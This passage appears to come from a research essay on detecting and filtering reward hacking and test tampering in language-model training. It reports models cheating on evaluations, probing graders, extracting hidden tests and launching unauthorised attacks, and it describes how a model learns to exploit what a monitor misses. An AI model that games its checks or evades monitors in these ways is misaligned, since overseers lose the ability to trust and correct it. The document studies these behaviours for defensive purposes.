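On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on the same answers as HaloScope, but with true labels, reached an AUROC of 0.810, only 2.4 points above HaloScope's 0.786. This gap is imprecise because HaloScope's AUROC was 0.755 with 500 unlabeled answers and 0.786 with 512, and twelve more answers are unlikely to have made that difference. With 100 unlabeled answers, it was already 0.733.

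The method also uses some labels. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold using a separate validation set of 100 questions with known answers. A classifier trained on those 100 questions would be a useful baseline. In the coding case, if 1% of runs were tampered with, 100 randomly chosen runs would contain about one tampered run, which is far too few to choose a threshold.

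The directions carried over well between sets of questions. HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA using directions found on TriviaQA and a classifier then trained on TruthfulQA answers. However, Du and colleagues acknowledge that HaloScope is still less effective when the unlabeled data differ drastically from the test data, and they leave this to future work.

A later method, described in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025), starts with 32 answers labeled true or false. It learns a single vector that, when added to the model's activations at a middle layer, makes true and false answers form separate clusters at the final layer. It then assigns provisional labels to the unlabeled answers, adds the most confidently labeled ones to the training set, and trains the vector again. On TruthfulQA, this reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with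 0.855 for training with full labels.

The provisional labels depend on an assumed share of false answers, which Park and colleagues take from the labeled set. This is reasonable if the 32 labeled examples are a random sample. But if only 1% of coding runs contained tampering, a random sample of 32 runs would have a 72% chance of containing none. If the developer instead picked 16 honest and 16 tampered runs, the assumed share of tampered runs in the pool would be half.

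*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) describes a way to train a probe without outside labels. The language model reasons step by step about whether a statement is correct, and the uncertainty in its reasoning serves as a provisional label for a probe on its internal states. The method relies on a model being more likely to make a false statement when it lacks knowledge. It seems less suitable for detecting tampering, because a model that deliberately skips a failing test may be quite certain about what it is doing.

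## Can tampering be filtered out of a real training run?

Researchers tested almost all of the detectors described so far on fixed collections of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the examples itself. It attempts a batch of tasks, gets a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The updated model then produces the next batch. If a filter misses an attempt that involves tampering, training rewards it, and the next batch may contain more attempts like it.

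### How often current models tamper

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it. The tests were hacking exercises with explicit rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, and probed the evaluation software for the answer, sometimes trying several methods in one run. METR reported similarly varied cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

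Cheating is especially common when a task has no honest solution. The table shows how often three models cheated on impossible coding problems. All the figures are second-hand. Those for Opus 4.7 come from All Things How, a technology site, and the others come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
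| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Rates are lower on tasks that a model can solve honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with an evaluation function. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. More capable models do not consistently cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists studies that disagree.

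Some shortcuts leave the tests untouched. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The fall is much smaller than the share of retrieved fixes, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Looking up a fix is not measurement tampering, because the bug is repaired, but the reward still goes to behavior the developer did not want to teach.

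The measured rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise appear never to cheat. This rate is more relevant to training, which mainly rewards passing solutions. In *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cheating made up 82% to 91% of passing solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B, before the researchers added penalties. A filter may therefore have to work with an anomaly share from under 1% to over 80%.

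### What judges catch

The usual filter is a language-model judge that reads each run and rates how suspicious it is. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test for such judges made up of 268 tampered coding runs, covering 54 kinds of tampering, and 249 honest ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, with instructions to make the tampering subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

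The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one run at a time and 63% when it was given runs in groups. These figures are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 score for tampered runs and the F1 score for honest ones. The paper sometimes describes them incorrectly as the share of tampered runs caught. Because the runs were split nearly evenly between tampered and honest, random guessing would score about 50%. A judge that raised no false alarms but caught only one tampered run in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 erred in this way, raising no false alarms but catching very few tampered runs.

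Every model judged better when it saw runs in groups instead of one at a time. Each group mixed unlabeled tampered and honest runs, so the judge could compare a suspicious run with the others. Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 points with groups of ten. Most of the improvement in naming the kind of tampering came from moving from one run to five. Judges also named it better when more of the group was honest, as the honest share ranged from 25% to 90%. Groups may therefore help least after a shortcut has spread to most of the model's attempts, which is when a developer most needs them.

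TRACE's groups also drew on many separate scenarios. In training, a group would more naturally contain repeated attempts at one task, which might make an unusual attempt easier to spot. Deshpande and colleagues did not test this.

The judges were fairly good at identifying tampering with tests, but poor at identifying leaked information and misuse of tools. They often passed a run because the user in the transcript had accepted the solution, or treated tampering as merely poor engineering.

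*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports better results for judges. The study had models solve programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and compared three detectors with human review: a judge, hidden tests, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. The two results are compatible because TRACE's runs were written to be hard to classify, while the models in *EvilGenie* took the shortcuts available.

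Neither benchmark includes the statistical detectors from earlier sections, so we can't rank them against judges. However, the methods have different weaknesses. A check for edited files needs no labels, but it misses programs that hard-code the expected outputs and can't tell a sabotaged test from a corrected one. A detector that compares the pool with a trusted set can find a shortcut nobody has described, but it also flags unfamiliar honest work. A judge can assess what an edit does, but choosing its threshold requires at least some runs known to be honest.

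### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 runs are tampered, and that a filter catches 80% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Tampered | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Left for training | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |

The filter removes more honest runs than tampered ones, but it lowers the tampered share from 5% to about 1.1%. In general, it multiplies the ratio of tampered to honest runs by:

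(1 − catch rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Here that is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. A second filter with the same rates would reduce the tampered share to about 0.23%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. The errors of two language-model judges probably aren't independent. The three best judges on TRACE gave the same verdict on 90.9% of runs, far more than would be expected from independent errors, given their modest scores.

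Losing 475 honest runs, only 5% of the total, matters more if they are mostly long or unusual repairs, because the model has the most to learn from those. METR had a similar problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting estimate of the task length the model could handle was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

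### When the misses are all alike

The 100 tampered runs left in the data could be a random fifth of every kind of tampering, or they could all be of one kind. They make up 1.1% of the data in both cases, but the effect on training is very different.

Suppose the filter catches every run in which the model edited a test and misses every run in which it hard-coded the expected outputs. At first, the model edits tests in 400 runs and hard-codes outputs in 100, so the filter catches 80% of the tampering. Suppose also that each round of training halves the number of runs with edited tests and doubles the number with hard-coded outputs.

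| Round | Edited tests | Hard-coded outputs | Alarms | Tampered share of unflagged runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 875 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 680 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 100 | 400 | 575 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 50 | 800 | 508 | 8.4% |

By the fourth round, the unchanged filter catches only 6% of tampered runs. Alarms have fallen by more than 40%, while the number of tampered runs has risen from 500 to 850. A developer who watched only the alarms would conclude that training was going well. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It says it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour.

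The halving and doubling are invented, but an experiment supports the idea that patterned misses are worse than random ones. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems it could pass by replacing the function that runs the tests. They penalised runs flagged by a probe, by a language-model judge, or by artificial filters that gave the right answer except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial filters prevented tampering as well as or better than the real ones, even when the real ones were at least as accurate before training.

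### Dropping runs or penalising them

A developer can drop a flagged run from training or penalize it. Dropping seems safer because an honest run flagged by mistake is lost rather than penalized. But dropping flagged runs doesn't train the model to stop tampering.

Wong and colleagues tested dropping with a perfect filter, which used the true labels to remove every run they defined as cheating. Tampering still took over in four of ten training runs. They counted a run as cheating only if the model replaced the test function and had no correct solution, so the filter left in runs where the model replaced the function but also solved the problem, and runs where the attempt to cheat failed.

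An example shows how this can encourage tampering. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem 16 times and favours attempts that score above the group's average. Passing earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. Suppose the model replaces the test function in eight of the 16 attempts, and finds a correct solution in two of those eight and in two of the other eight. Replacing the function therefore does not help it solve the problem. The filter drops the six attempts that passed only because of the replaced function.

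| Attempts left | Number | Average reward | Compared with group average (1.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test function replaced | 2 | 3.5 | +1.8 |
| Test function left alone | 8 | 1.25 | −0.45 |

Every remaining attempt that replaced the function succeeded, while most of the others failed. Training therefore reinforces replacing the function. Dropping all eight attempts that replaced it would avoid this, so it is better to filter by what the model did than by whether its cheating succeeded. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues labeled 173,561 coding runs and found that training detectors on labels that marked attempted shortcuts, whether or not they worked, substantially improved detection.

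Penalties change the model's incentives directly. Suppose that the penalty equals the reward for passing, that tampering always passes, and that honest attempts pass with probability s. Measured in units of that reward:

average for tampering = 1 − catch rate

average for honest work = s − false alarm rate

Honest work earns more reward than tampering if the catch rate minus the false alarm rate is greater than 1 − s. The filter with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate meets this condition if the model can honestly solve more than 25% of the tasks. If the filter never catches a certain kind of tampering, honest work can't earn more reward than that tampering at any success rate.

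The formula helps explain why difficulty matters. Without any filter, tampering took over in all of Wong and colleagues' training runs on hard problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. The formula can also be used to compare judges. On a fixed set of coding runs, the judge Kimi K2.5 caught 87.1% of tampering with a false alarm rate of 4.7%, so honest work would be the better strategy at success rates above 18%. Qwen3 235B caught 67.3% with a false alarm rate of 3.5%, which raises that threshold to about 36%. The model's actual success rate was about 35% when tampering began to increase rapidly.

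Such calculations are only a rough guide. GLM 5.1 performed almost identically to Qwen3 235B on the fixed set, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of problems without the loophole, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. Stronger penalties could also make training collapse. In one set-up with a penalty proportional to the filter's score and twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended in useless answers.

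### Why the detector's assumptions expire

Several methods in earlier sections need the share of anomalies as an input and mislabel honest runs if the assumed value is too high. A value that was right at first becomes too high if training reduces tampering. But if the share rises to the levels that Jiang and colleagues saw, most passing runs are tampered, and robust estimates such as the median and the MCD fail because they require most runs to be honest.

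The trusted set also goes out of date. The 200 checked runs came from an earlier version of the model, which may have written shorter programs and used different tools. As the model improves, its honest runs differ more from them, so trusted-pool shift grows even if the tasks stay the same. If the detector reads activations, the developer can get current ones by feeding the old runs through the updated model, but those runs still contain only the old model's behaviour.

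The model may also learn what the filter misses, as Wong and colleagues observed with both probes and judges.

### Filtering anyway, with random audits

An imperfect filter is still useful if it keeps tampering from becoming established. Jiang and colleagues applied strong penalties based on a detector that reads the model's internal states, which reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. They report that the model kept its honest, correct solutions and that the detector remained accurate as the model changed. This result is more encouraging than Wong and colleagues' first tests, but the detector relied on a very large set of labeled runs, which a developer facing a new kind of tampering would not have.

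Wong and colleagues also got better results after changing their set-up. In a task where a model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts, the first judge had no effect. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier examples, cut the rate of invention by 86 percentage points. In a medical task, dropping the runs flagged by a more sensitive probe and using easier questions cut how often the model agreed with patients' wrong guesses by 22 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. They conclude that none of their methods eliminated the problem without reducing performance, and that filtering is no substitute for closing loopholes in the tasks.

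There is also evidence that letting tampering through has wider consequences. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that a version of Claude Opus that had not yet learned to exploit its rewards never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the later misbehaviour. They expect reward hacking to be very hard to remove from large training runs, and recommend monitoring the transcripts along with other precautions. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the same system to communicate.

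People can check only a small share of runs, so it matters which ones they read. In the first round of the example, 200 randomly chosen flagged runs would include about 91 tampered ones. Checking these is an efficient way to confirm cases and collect labels, but it would not find hard-coded outputs, which the filter never flags. A random 200 from all 10,000 runs would include only about ten tampered runs, but two of those would be runs the filter had missed. In later rounds, the expected number of missed runs in such a sample would rise to 4, 8 and 16, while the filter flagged fewer runs.

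An audit of this size can give an early warning but can't measure the share of missed runs precisely. Two missed runs in 200 are consistent with a true share of about 0.1% to 3.6%, and there is a 13% chance of finding none in the first round. AISI instead tests its monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found. This takes less work, but it could underestimate how much the monitor misses if the cases that are easy for people to spot are also easy for the monitor.

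Random audits also renew the trusted set, because runs that reviewers find honest can replace older trusted runs. The new runs come from the current model and, if the developer draws the sample before filtering, include difficult and odd-looking work in the right proportions. A sample of only unflagged runs would leave out the honest runs most likely to cause false alarms. None of these experiments included such audits, so the argument for them rests on sampling theory.

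The main practical difficulty is that some runs will be too hard for the reviewers to judge. If they replace these with easier ones, the trusted set becomes unrepresentative again. They should record each hard run as undecided and, where possible, pass it to a specialist. The developer can then use the share of undecided runs as an upper limit on how much tampering the audit could have missed in its sample.
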